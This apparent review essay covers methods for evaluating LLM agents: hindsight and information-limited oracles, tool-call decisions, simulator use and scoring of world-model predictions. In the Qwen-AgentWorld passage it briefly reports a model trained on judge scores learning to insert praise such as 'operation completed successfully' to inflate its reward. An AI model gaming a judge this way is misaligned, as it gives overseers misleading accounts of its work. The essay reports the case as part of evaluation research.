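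Nobody knows the ideal penalty for a web agent. An oracle without a penalty still gives a valid upper limit, so a small gap between it and the best fixed rule means that little can be gained over that rule. A large gap is much less informative, because the oracle's hindsight may account for all of it.

### Two oracles for checking an agent's memory

In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by using a different oracle for each job. They study agents that act on facts remembered from earlier sessions. A shipping address stored sixty days ago may be good enough for routine documents but worth confirming before the agent ships something valuable. Their program, AMV-Guard, decides before each consequential action whether to proceed, check a remembered fact or decline.

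In the test, the experimenters save the state of a simulated environment called ToolSandbox and secretly change something in most of the cases. The agent then works from memory until it proposes its first consequential action. The experimenters freeze that action.

One oracle has access to the changed world and identifies which outdated facts the action depends on. Wang and colleagues use it to audit the test cases and to check whether AMV-Guard found the right facts. They instead judge its decisions against an exact planner, which calculates the best policy from AMV-Guard's own beliefs and each check's cost and reliability.

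Before its first check, an agent cannot tell a case in which nothing has changed from one in which a critical fact has changed, so it must make the same choice in both. An oracle that knows the truth would proceed in the first case and check in the second, so every agent would be marked wrong in one of them. Regret measured against that oracle would mix poor decisions with uncertainty that no decision could have removed.

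Wang and colleagues measured the total loss from bad outcomes and from running checks in 2,000 controlled cases. The average was 0.381 for the exact planner, 0.424 for AMV-Guard, and 0.455 for a version that chose its checks in advance. The planner used more than one check in 38% of cases, while AMV-Guard did so in 7%. In this experiment, AMV-Guard valued each check as if it were the last, a shortcut that Hay and colleagues found makes agents stop too early.

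On the main ToolSandbox test, the full version of AMV-Guard matched the planner on every reported measure. Wang and colleagues rightly describe this as agreement within the modelled problem. The planner uses the same beliefs as AMV-Guard, so if those beliefs are wrong, both can make the same mistake and the regret will still be zero. When AMV-Guard used the language model's raw confidence instead of corrected probabilities, it never checked anything and allowed harmful actions in 65.8% of cases, compared with none after the correction. Anyone using this kind of oracle therefore has to test the accuracy of the beliefs separately.

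### STOCKTAKE: an oracle that sees what the agent sees

A stricter oracle starts from the agent's observations and forms its own beliefs. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, July 2026) introduces a benchmark in which this is possible. A language model manages an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six conditions are hidden from it, including demand, the supplier's health and congestion at the port. Each week it reads a dashboard of noisy signs of these conditions, places an order and writes down its reasons. The hidden conditions don't respond to its actions, so every policy faces the same events.

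The oracle is a Bayes filter combined with a simple planner. The filter keeps a probability for each hidden condition and updates it from the same dashboard. The planner then simulates about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of actions in each and takes the one with the lowest average cost. At the other end of the scale is a floor policy that always orders up to a fixed level and ignores the symptoms. The skill score places the agent between the two:

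$$\text{skill}=\frac{C_{\text{floor}}-C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{floor}}-C_{\text{oracle}}}$$

Skill is the share of headroom captured, calculated from costs instead of values. In one simulation, the floor's cost was \$9,101, the oracle's averaged \$6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5's was \$8,539. The model therefore captured \$562 of the \$2,169 headroom, for a skill of 0.26.

| Model | Hidden problems named (%) | Average skill | Simulations cheaper than the floor (of 50) |
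|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 0.62 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88 | 0.49 | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87 | −0.13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84 | −0.23 | 28 |

The four models recognised the problems about equally well but differed greatly in how much they spent. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed a two-week canal closure. It then locked in freight rates for four weeks and ordered 80 units, although demand was about 20 a week and 117 units were already on their way. Its skill in that run was −1.45.

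Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting on what they know. The negative scores are good evidence for this, because a rule that ignored every symptom would have cost less. The rest of the gap is harder to interpret, since the oracle also has the true parameters of the simulation. Port congestion, for example, has an 85% chance of continuing from one week to the next, but the models receive only a description in words. A model may recognise congestion but order the wrong amount because it misjudges how long the congestion will last. Giving the models the same numbers would show how much of the gap this explains.

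The oracle is also not the best possible policy. It considers only three order sizes, and it never buys the reports that reveal the true state of the canal or a supplier, although the models can buy them. In 33 of the 196 runs that could be scored, a model did better than the oracle's average.

### How much of the gap is avoidable?

In *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (October 2026), Vatsa and Eiers directly measured how much an agent loses when information is hidden from it. They propose "Bellman language models", in which a solver works out an agent's recurring decisions in advance and the language model handles the rest. They used a simulated coding task with 46 states, hidden variables and known probabilities so that they could compare decisions exactly. Each move takes minutes of work.

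| Controller | Expected minutes per task |
|---|---|
| Sees the hidden state | 18.82 |
| Tracks beliefs about the hidden state (QMDP) | 27.9 |
| Best fixed move for each observed state | 29.94 |
| Language model, after reasoning | 32.21 |
| Language model, quick choices | 32.96 |

The model's quick choices waste 14.1 minutes compared with the controller that sees everything. But a controller that tracks beliefs without seeing the hidden state achieved 27.9 minutes, so 5.1 of the wasted minutes, or 36%, are demonstrably avoidable. About 3.0 of them come from choosing worse moves than the best fixed table, and the other 2.0 from not tracking beliefs. The remaining 9.1 minutes are lost for lack of information that, according to Vatsa and Eiers, no available move reveals. Planning up to six moves ahead did not improve the belief tracker, which suggests that little more is achievable.

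The quick choices matched the fixed table in only 54% of states, yet using them added just 10% to the time. Most of the disagreements must have added little time or occurred in states that the task rarely reaches.

Vatsa and Eiers also ran a control that STOCKTAKE lacks. They had a language model estimate the probabilities and gave its estimates to the solver. Following the resulting table took 29.94 minutes, the same as following the table based on the true probabilities. The model's estimates were therefore good enough to support better decisions than the model made. This result may not hold as well in a real project, because Claude wrote the simulated world and Claude models also made the estimates and the choices.

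### When the better result is only luck

An oracle can overstate the headroom even when it has no hidden information. Suppose planning and not planning each succeed half the time at some decision point, and an experimenter runs each once. Both runs fail a quarter of the time, so an oracle that picks the better result succeeds 75% of the time. This seems to leave 25 points of headroom, even though no choice can succeed more than half the time. With three equally good levels of effort, the oracle would seem to succeed 87.5% of the time.

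*The Capability Frontier* (2026) defines the true oracle by each option's expected performance, meaning its average over unlimited runs. An experimenter has only estimates from a few runs, and picking the highest estimate favours whichever option happened to be lucky. For two options that each succeed half the time, with $K$ runs of each, the false headroom is

$$\frac{1}{2}\binom{2K}{K}4^{-K}\approx\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi K}}$$

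The oracle's error falls from 25 percentage points with one run to 12.3 with five, 8.8 with ten and 2.8 with a hundred. Testing more decision points improves the estimate of planning's average effect, but it does not reduce the oracle's error, which has the same sign at every point because the oracle keeps only the lucky results.

*When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. The study collected 30 answers per problem from each of several language models and calculated what an oracle choosing between models would have scored with only one answer from each. For one pair of models, the score ranged from 95.2% to 98.0% depending on which answers were used, while the headroom estimated from all 30 answers was just 0.58 points.

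STOCKTAKE is less exposed to this error because it does not select the luckier of two results. The oracle's cost is an average of 20 runs. Each model had only one run per simulation, which makes individual scores unreliable, but the noise should not favour either the models or the oracle.

### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

The usual correction is to split the runs in half. The experimenter uses one half to decide which option is better at each decision point and the other to measure how well that option does. If both options succeed 50% of the time, the chosen one will also average 50% in the second half, so the false headroom disappears.

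Choosing options on one set of runs and scoring them on another tends to underestimate the headroom. Suppose that at each decision point one option succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, and that planning is the better option at half of the points. Always planning and never planning both succeed 55% of the time, so the true headroom is five points. With five runs of each option, choosing and scoring on the same runs gives an oracle score of 67.9%, or 12.9 points of headroom. Choosing on five runs and scoring on five others gives 56.2%, or 1.2 points, because five runs of each option identify the better one only 62% of the time.

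*When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (2026) found both errors in estimates of how much programs that search for short delivery routes could gain from giving some problems more attempts than others. The true gain could be calculated exactly within a fixed pool of 800 solutions per problem. Choosing and scoring on the same noisy estimates overstated it by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, while splitting the pool between the two steps understated it by a factor of three to seven. An earlier version of the study took near-zero split estimates as evidence that there was nothing to gain. It is therefore safer to report both figures and add runs until they are close.

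Experimenters can also estimate how much headroom chance alone would produce. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) recommends running every option equally often on the same problems and comparing the measured gap with the gap in shuffled data with no real specialisation. The experimenter should also check that the test could detect a gain large enough to matter, since otherwise a negative result means little. One of the method's tests can be unreliable because it makes an assumption about how differences in overall quality affect success rates. In a simulation that broke this assumption, the test reported specialisation 33% of the time.

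Some headroom remains after repeated runs. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) first estimated from single answers that an oracle choosing among nine language models would be right 82.7% of the time, 14.3 points more than the best router. The researchers then collected ten answers from each model to each of 5,000 questions and counted a model as correct if its majority answer was. The oracle's score stayed close to the original. A majority vote is more reliable than a single answer, so this result doesn't measure how often one call to the chosen model would be right, but it shows that luck was not the main source of the oracle's lead over the best router.

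Repeated runs don't solve the problem of hidden information, however, because restoring a checkpoint also restores whatever the agent could not see. If the prize is in the left box and the agent always guesses left, every replay will make looking appear unnecessary. To find out whether the agent was right to look, the experimenter has to move the prize while keeping the visible history the same.

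## How well do agents decide when to think, simulate or call a tool?

In the published comparisons, agents choose when to use a tool somewhat better than chance, but often no better than a fixed rule. The most direct evidence comes from questions that need at most one tool call, because the runs with and without the tool are both short and easy to do. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on six sets of questions with two tools, web search and a calculator.

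Each model answered every question once without the tool, once when forced to use it, and once when free to choose. The call's "true utility" is the forced score minus the unaided score, and the hindsight oracle calls the tool whenever this is above zero. A model has a "true need" when its unaided answer is not good enough. Wu and colleagues separate need from utility because a model may need help that the tool can't give.

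### Searching for 500 names

In one task, the agent writes a paragraph about each of 500 names taken from real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o splits each answer into claims and checks them online, and the score is the share of claims that are correct. The table gives the scores, with the share of questions on which the agent searched in brackets. The last two columns give the share of headroom captured, first with never searching as the baseline and then with always searching. These shares are approximate because the scores are rounded.

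| Model | Never search | Always search | Own choice | Oracle | Captured, from never | Captured, from always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) | 55% | −80% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) | 56% | −14% |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) | 74% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) | 48% | 0% |
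| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) | 0% | −260% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) | 0% | −13% |

No model beat the rule of always searching, but the scores include no penalty for searching, which favours that rule. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.04 lower than always searching would have, with 70% fewer searches. Letting it choose when to search is therefore the better policy for any developer who would give up about 0.06 of a point on a question to avoid one search.

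GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.5 searched about equally often but made different mistakes. Searching raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 0.11, whereas searching for a random 30% of the names would have raised it by about 0.045. It therefore chose well which names to search for, but searched too seldom. GPT-5.5 searched nearly as often as the oracle but must have searched for the wrong names, because it scored no higher than it would have by never searching, which would have cost less money.

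The call rates are less certain than the scores. A second table in the paper lists 172 searches for the Mistral model, while the first lists none. The two tables also differ for several other models but agree on GPT-OSS-120B.

### How much of GPT-5.5's gap could be luck?

Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so their results don't confirm that GPT-5.5 could have scored 0.94 by choosing better. They ran the model at temperature 1, which makes its output random, because temperature 0 was unavailable. The oracle took the better of two single results for each name, so its score includes lucky answers.

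The better of the two answers averages 0.94, while the two policies average 0.85 and 0.86, so the two scores for the same name must differ by about 0.17 on average. Chance alone would produce that difference if each score varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.15, which is little more than one claim changing between right and wrong in an answer with eight claims. The real variation could be smaller, but without repeated runs we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.94 and the policies' averages comes from poor choices and how much from luck.

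The finding that GPT-5.5 gained nothing by choosing for itself doesn't depend on the oracle, because it comes from comparing two ordinary averages. GPT-5.5 (April 2026 version) was the newest model in the study. Models released since then may choose better, but finding out would require repeating the three runs on them.

The other six models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness in their writing but none of the noise from the search engine or the judge. For GPT-OSS-120B, the experimenters repeated the task with three other search engines. The model's own choices always scored 0.72 or 0.73, and the oracle always scored 0.81 or 0.82. The averages are therefore stable, but repeating the task doesn't remove the oracle's bias.

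### When a tool makes the answer worse

For the name "Sky Blue", GPT-OSS-120B described the colour when it didn't search, and every claim was correct. When it was given search results about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, it wrote about the club instead and scored 0.58. Searching lowered the accuracy band for 32% of the names whose unaided answers were at least 90% correct, and raised it for 44% of the rest.

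Forcing GPT-5.5 to search lowered its accuracy on 314 short factual questions from 65% to 57%. The oracle, which picks the better option for each question, reached 76%. Searching therefore corrected the answers to about 11% of the questions and spoiled those to about 19%. When GPT-5.5 could choose, it searched for 49% of the questions and answered 66% correctly. Wu and colleagues limited every reply to 512 tokens, which may have left the model too little room to use the search results.

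The calculator produced a more extreme case. On word problems with very large numbers, Llama-3.2-3B solved 18% unaided and 2% when it had to use the calculator. Using it corrected 10 wrong answers but made 219 right answers wrong. When the model could choose, it called the calculator on 97% of the problems and again solved 2%. The calculator works perfectly, so the model must be filling in the request incorrectly or misusing the result. Even so, a good regulator for this agent would not call the calculator.

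Across all 42 combinations of model and task, letting the model decide scored higher than both fixed rules in three, matched the better rule in 22 and scored lower than it in 17. This comparison slightly favours the fixed rules, because the better one was chosen after the results were known. Some of the ties reflect well on the model. On 500 questions from real users, GPT-5.5 scored 0.87, the same as always searching, with 32% of the searches. In many other ties, however, the model called the tool nearly every time.

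### Recognising the need and acting on it

A regulator may call a tool at the wrong times because the model has no internal signal of whether it needs one, or because it has that signal and doesn't act on it. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tried to separate these failures in four small models. Each model attempted 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, ten times each without tools. If a model failed a question even once, they counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then offered the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it used it.

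The models' decisions conflicted with these labels in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. One can also use the published counts to compare the models with the better of two fixed rules, never calling a tool and always calling one, and to calculate chance-corrected agreement.

| Model | Task | Mismatch, own choice (%) | Mismatch, better fixed rule (%) | Kappa |
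|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 41.7 | 14.5 (never) | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-4B | Arithmetic | 26.5 | 20.9 (never) | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 38.5 | 40.6 (never) | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Arithmetic | 54.0 | 47.9 (always) | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 31.1 | 26.3 (never) | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | TruthfulQA | 41.8 | 31.3 (never) | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 30.8 | 27.9 (never) | 0.23 |
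| Llama-3.2-3B | TruthfulQA | 32.8 | 27.2 (never) | 0.09 |

In seven of the eight cases, a fixed rule would have produced fewer mismatches than the model's own decisions. In the arithmetic test, Llama-3.2-3B agreed with the labels slightly less often than it would have by making the same number of calls at random.

No single adjustment would correct all of these errors. Qwen3-8B made 1,526 unnecessary tool calls on arithmetic and missed only 140 necessary ones, but on TruthfulQA it missed more necessary calls than it made unnecessary ones. Llama-3.2-3B failed to call a tool on 1,559 arithmetic problems that it could not solve reliably.

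Like any agreement score, these mismatches don't measure lost value, and the labels don't show whether the tool would have helped. The labels also depend on the number of attempts, since a problem that the model gets right nine times out of ten is still labelled as needing the tool. With five attempts instead of ten, the average share of arithmetic problems labelled this way falls from 32.0% to 26.2%.

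To look for the cause, Cheng and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the models' hidden states, which are the numbers a network computes while it reads a question. One probe predicted whether the tool was necessary and another whether the model would call it. The researchers classed an error as a failure to recognise the need if the first probe was wrong and the model acted in line with it, and as a failure to act if that probe was right and the model did the opposite.

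The researchers traced individual questions this way for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and attributed most of the mismatch in both tasks to failures to act. The paper shows this split only in a diagram, but another of its experiments provides a numerical check. In that experiment, the researchers used the probe's output to choose between calling the tool and answering directly, and forced the model to follow that choice.

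| Model | Task | Mismatch, model decides (%) | Mismatch, probe decides (%) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 41.6 | 9.4 | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 30.5 | 19.9 | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 37.8 | 14.8 | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 28.7 | 15.9 | 45% |

If this is the probe used in the diagram, the remaining mismatch consists of the probe's errors, so recognition failures can't account for more than that. Failing to act would then account for at least 77% of the arithmetic mismatch for Qwen3-8B and at least 61% for Llama-3.1-8B. On TruthfulQA, the minimums are 35% and 45% respectively, so failing to act could account for most of the mismatch, but these figures don't establish that it does.

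It is less clear whether the models "know" they need help, as the paper's title suggests. A trained probe can extract information that the model never uses. For example, long arithmetic expressions are usually harder, so a probe might do well just by detecting length. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about recognition is correlational. Their evidence about action is stronger, because shifting the hidden states in the direction found by the action probe reversed between 66% and 100% of the mistaken decisions. The signal is useful for improving decisions whether or not the model "knows" it needs help.

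Wu and colleagues also trained small classifiers on hidden states, with less consistent results. Their estimator of need raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on the 500 names from 0.72 to 0.76, the same as always searching, with 28% fewer searches. On the questions from real users, it lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.50, worse than never searching. Across 33 model-task pairs, it scored higher than letting the model choose in 12 and lower in 15.

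The estimator did better when the experimenters allowed tool calls on at most 40% of the questions, scoring higher in 20 of the 33 pairs and lower in seven. But the comparison is uneven, because the estimator ranked all the questions before using any calls, while the model used its allowance on the first questions where it chose to call the tool. A model that sees questions one at a time can't know whether a later one will need the tool more.

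Estimators of utility worked less well than estimators of need. This makes sense, because need depends only on the question and the model, while utility also depends on what the tool will return and how the model will use it.

Asking a model whether it needs a tool is a poor substitute for watching what it does. When Cheng and colleagues first asked their models whether a tool was necessary, yes or no, the answers matched the labels poorly, and Llama-3.1-8B answered no for every TruthfulQA question. Asking also changed 18% to 49% of the models' later decisions about whether to call a tool, compared with when they were only asked to solve the problem.

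### Agents with a perfect simulator

In these experiments, a bad result can come from a bad tool. Qian et al. ruled this out by using a copy of the environment itself as the simulator, so the outcomes it showed were accurate. They tested nine models that can process images on four interactive tasks: crossing a frozen lake, finding an object in a house, moving objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes onto targets. They ran the models first without the simulator, then with the option to use it, and finally with an instruction to simulate before every real action.

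| Model | Episodes with optional simulation (%) | Success without simulator (%) | Success, optional (%) | Success, forced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5 | 27 | 22 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 18.1 | 40 | 36 | 30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.1 | 41 | 43 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 20.8 | 47 | 48 | 38 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6 | 35 | 27 | 23 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.1 | 42 | 38 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
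| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53.2 | 40 | 34 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.1 | 37 | 33 | 24 |

Optional access to the simulator lowered success for six models, left one unchanged and raised two by one or two points. Forced simulation was worse for all nine. Since the simulator was exact, false predictions can't explain these losses.

The limit on turns explains part of the drops in success under forced simulation. Each episode ended after 15 turns, and simulations counted toward that limit along with real moves. When forced to simulate, GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulator calls in 14.4 turns, which left about two turns for real moves, compared with 9.3 without the simulator. The limit constrained GPT-5 less, since it averaged 4.4 calls in 11.3 turns, but its success still fell by nine points. A fair test of forced simulation would limit only the real moves and count simulations separately.

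The comparison of individual episodes is also noisy. In the house, Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the optional simulator in only about one episode in 300. The run with access to the simulator succeeded where the run without it failed in 15.3% of episodes, and the reverse happened in 15.7%. Almost all of these differences came from the prompts and chance, because the model so rarely simulated. An oracle that picked the better run for each episode would have succeeded in 53% of episodes, compared with 38% without access and 37% with it, but almost none of that 15-point gain could come from better decisions about when to simulate.

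The same thing happened with questions about pictures, for which Qian et al. used a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never called the generator, but between 7% and 16% of its results on each benchmark still switched between right and wrong. Qian et al. count these changes as cases where the simulator helped or hurt.

This weakens the paper's explanation of why simulation fails. Qian et al. studied 60 cases by hand and drew up eight reasons why simulation helps and eight why it hurts. They then used GPT-4o to label the two runs of each case with a main reason and any contributing ones. Its most common labels for failures were repeated actions and excessive planning in the interactive tasks, and unclear requests and misread results in the tasks with pictures.

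GPT-4o's main reason matched the human one in 82% of the original 60 cases. But the experimenters derived the categories from those same cases, so agreement may be lower on new ones. The procedure as described also does not exclude cases in which the agent never simulated, and a model asked to explain a difference will probably give a reason even when the difference was due to chance.

Qian et al. also found that episodes with more simulator calls succeeded less often. They take this as a sign that the agents were uncertain, which is plausible, but harder episodes would produce the same pattern even if every call helped. The experiment shows that these agents rarely benefited from accurate predictions, but not how much of the problem was choosing when to simulate rather than reading the simulated images or acting on them.

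### Comparing with a good schedule

Always planning and never planning may both be poor baselines. Paglieri and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B, without further training, in two text-based environments. In one, the agent finds its way through a network but can see only the part near it. The other is Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-like game. They told the model to plan at every step, every second step, every fourth step and so on, or never, and ran each version from 100 different starting points.

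Agents did best in both environments when they planned at an intermediate frequency. Planning more often used more tokens and, beyond a certain point, lowered performance. The researchers attribute the drop to unstable behaviour, in which each new plan makes the agent retrace its steps or switch goals. A regulator that beats both always planning and never planning may therefore have learned only a sensible interval. To show that it has learned more than that, it must also beat the best fixed interval.

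The researchers also trained a smaller Llama model on 1,024 games in which a larger model had planned at various intervals, then improved it with reinforcement learning. This agent learned faster than one trained never to plan and reached difficult goals more consistently, which shows that planning helped. But the four main versions either chose when to plan or never planned. None planned at a fixed interval, so the results don't show whether the agent had learned good timing.

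*DiffAdapt* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a related decision, how long a model should reason about a question. It gave Qwen3-4B three strategies, each with its own prompt, temperature and token limit. "Normal" allows the full number of tokens, "easy" allows 40% of that number, and "hard" allows 50%, on the assumption that the model will probably fail hard problems anyway and should use fewer tokens on them. For each question, an oracle picks the strategy that gives a correct answer with the fewest tokens. Across eight benchmarks, the oracle was on average 7.2% more accurate than the best single strategy used for every question. It used from 198 tokens per question on school mathematics to 4,675 on a competition for strong students.

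If no strategy solves a problem, the oracle also picks the strategy that uses the fewest tokens. This makes sense for saving tokens, but it means the oracle can choose a short answer either because the problem is trivial or because no strategy solves it. The share of problems assigned to each strategy is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning the solvable problems need.

Luck may also inflate the gain in accuracy, as with GPT-5.5. One control would be to run the best single strategy three times and let the oracle choose among those answers. Only the extra accuracy from choosing among three different strategies, compared with this control, would be evidence that different problems need different amounts of thought.

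## How is a predicted state checked against the observed one?

A planner's predictions are easier to test than a regulator's decisions in that a single run of the task supplies both the prediction and the outcome to compare it with. To test a decision, an experimenter has to run the task once with each option. To check a prediction, the experimenter records what the planner expects, lets the agent act, finds the observation that the prediction refers to and scores the match.

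### Recording the prediction and the outcome

The agent has to make its prediction before it sees the result. SR2AM writes expected outcomes into its plans, so its transcripts already contain them. The experimenter can ask other agents for a prediction. The prompt in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) gives the model the task, the history, the current observation and the chosen action. The model reasons, then writes the next observation it predicts between two tags, so a program can separate the prediction from the reasoning.

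Asking the agent for its prediction in a copy of the conversation is safer, because the question can change what the agent does next, as Cheng and colleagues found when they asked models whether they needed a tool. The answer shows what the model can predict, but not whether the planner used that prediction.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports this kind of test in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. A world model that kept learning alongside the agent predicted 84% to 86% of observations exactly, apart from spacing. The accuracy of one that stopped learning fell from 81% to 68%. The comparison is slightly uneven because each model made predictions for its own agent, and the agents faced different situations.

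The experimenters also counted certain events separately. The model that kept learning predicted 99% of the game's command rejections, but only 73% to 75% of episode endings. An average over all steps would hide that weakness, because few steps end an episode.

### One prediction, several scores

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, the text game of household chores. The task was to put a knife on a side table, and the proposed action was to go to a countertop. The model predicted that the countertop would hold a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. It actually held 12 objects of eight kinds: butterknives, dish sponges, forks, a mug, a soap bottle, a spatula, a spoon and wine bottles.

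| Measure | Result for this prediction |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 |
| Overlap of object kinds (F1), same names only | 0.31 |
| Overlap of object kinds (F1), similar names allowed | 0.62 |
| Embedding distance | Correct if below 0.2 (the paper gives no distance for this example) |
| Picking the true state from two candidates | Probably correct |
| Judge who requires all task-critical information | Wrong |

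Exact match would also give zero to a complete list in a different order. The F1 score gives partial credit:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{matches}}{\text{kinds predicted}+\text{kinds observed}}=\frac{2\times 2}{5+8}\approx 0.31$$

Only the spoon and the fork match by name. If the experimenter also accepts "bottle" for a wine bottle and "knife" for a butterknife, the score doubles. But ALFWorld treats knives and butterknives as different objects, so the looser rule counts the one mistake that matters to the task as correct. F1 also rewards long lists. A prediction that named 20 kinds of kitchen object, including all eight on the countertop, would score 0.57 without identifying anything specific to this countertop.

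An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between the lists for the predicted and observed states measures how far apart they are in meaning, and the prediction passes if that distance is within a limit set by the experimenter. According to the paper, a limit above about 0.5 lets generic descriptions pass, while one below about 0.1 requires a near-exact match. Embeddings are poor at checking structured data, because a wrong value in one field of a tool's reply may barely change the distance. For such replies, the researchers used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

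People also judged predictions, without knowing which model had written each one, as a comparison for the automatic scores. After training, 76.2% of predictions in ALFWorld passed the automatic check and 67.0% passed the human one. In a customer-service benchmark, the figures were 73.8% and 61.0%. The people judged a smaller sample, so chance may explain part of the gap, but the automatic pass rate was also higher than the human one on both benchmarks before training.

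A judge can avoid the problem of wording by reading the prediction and deciding which of two real observations it describes. In the kitchen example, if the choices were the countertop and the inside of a fridge, the judge would pick the countertop because the prediction names it. But the model could have copied that name from the action, so the prediction would pass even with most of the objects wrong. The alternative has to be similar enough to the real outcome that a clue like this isn't enough to tell them apart.

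A language-model judge can allow for differences in wording and importance, but it can also reward a persuasive style. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the judge compares the prediction with the real observation and scores it from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. File contents and calculations must match exactly, but a process ID only has to look valid. When the researchers used these scores as a training reward, the model learned to insert praise such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". They countered this with automatic checks of correctness and exact matching where only one answer is possible.

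Three judges gave different absolute marks but ranked the world models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. The marks are therefore more reliable for comparing models than for deciding whether one is good enough. The average can also hide a serious error, since a prediction that gets 1 for factual accuracy and 5 for everything else still averages 4.2.

### Exact match and hidden information

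*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, traces exact-match testing of these models to ByteSized32-State-Prediction, a 2024 benchmark built from text games. Even strong models of that time scored modestly on it, particularly on arithmetic and on changes the agent had not caused.

Fine-tuned models have since done much better. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each model the real history up to some step and the agent's action, and counted a prediction as correct only if both the next observation and the task reward matched the real ones. The environments include TextWorld (another text game), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and StableToolBench (a collection of tool calls).

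| World model | ALFWorld (%) | ScienceWorld (%) | TextWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | StableToolBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 46.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 | 48.9 |

Three examples nearly quadrupled GPT-5's exact-match score in ScienceWorld. The examples may have taught it something about how the game works, but they also showed it how the game's replies are worded, and an exact-match score can't separate the two effects. On StableToolBench, the fine-tuned model scored 79.2% on a measure of shared words rather than exact match.

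The near-perfect score in ALFWorld also depends on the information the world model was given. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the experimenters gave it a full description of the starting state, including things hidden from the agent, so it could look up what was on each countertop and only had to apply the rules. The model in the knife example had no such description. Its reasoning listed what a countertop "typically contains", so it was apparently guessing from general knowledge of kitchens. A score should therefore be reported with the information the world model was given, for the same reason that a regulator needs an information-limited oracle.

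### Predicting that nothing changes

Most actions change only a small part of the state. If a click changes 10 lines of a 1,000-line web page, a model that copies the old page gets 99% of the lines right. An experimenter should therefore always score a copy of the previous state as a baseline.

*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this baseline matters. It gave language models a grid of about 250 cells, exact rules and a list of events, such as moving an object or filling a region, and asked for the final grid. After 64 events, copying the starting grid got about half the cells right but never the whole grid. The last column below shows how much of the gap between copying and a perfect score each model closed.

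| Model | Valid grids (of 192) | Cells correct (%) | Cells correct by copying (%) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 191 | 81.6 | 51.0 | 62% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 58 | 90.5 | 49.5 | 81% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 137 | 52.4 | 50.9 | 3% |

MiniMax M2.5 got more than half the cells right but was barely better than a copy. Claude 5 Sonnet has the highest accuracy only because this measure leaves out the 134 tasks for which the model returned no valid grid. Exact match counts those tasks as failures.

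Xu and colleagues also separate errors in cells that should have changed from errors in cells that should have stayed the same. On a web page, the first kind would be missing the effect of a click, and the second would be inventing one. Having the model predict only the change also reduces the advantage of copying. The survey by Li and colleagues recommends predicting only the change for long web pages and predicting the full state when it is compact.

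### Predictions too vague to fail

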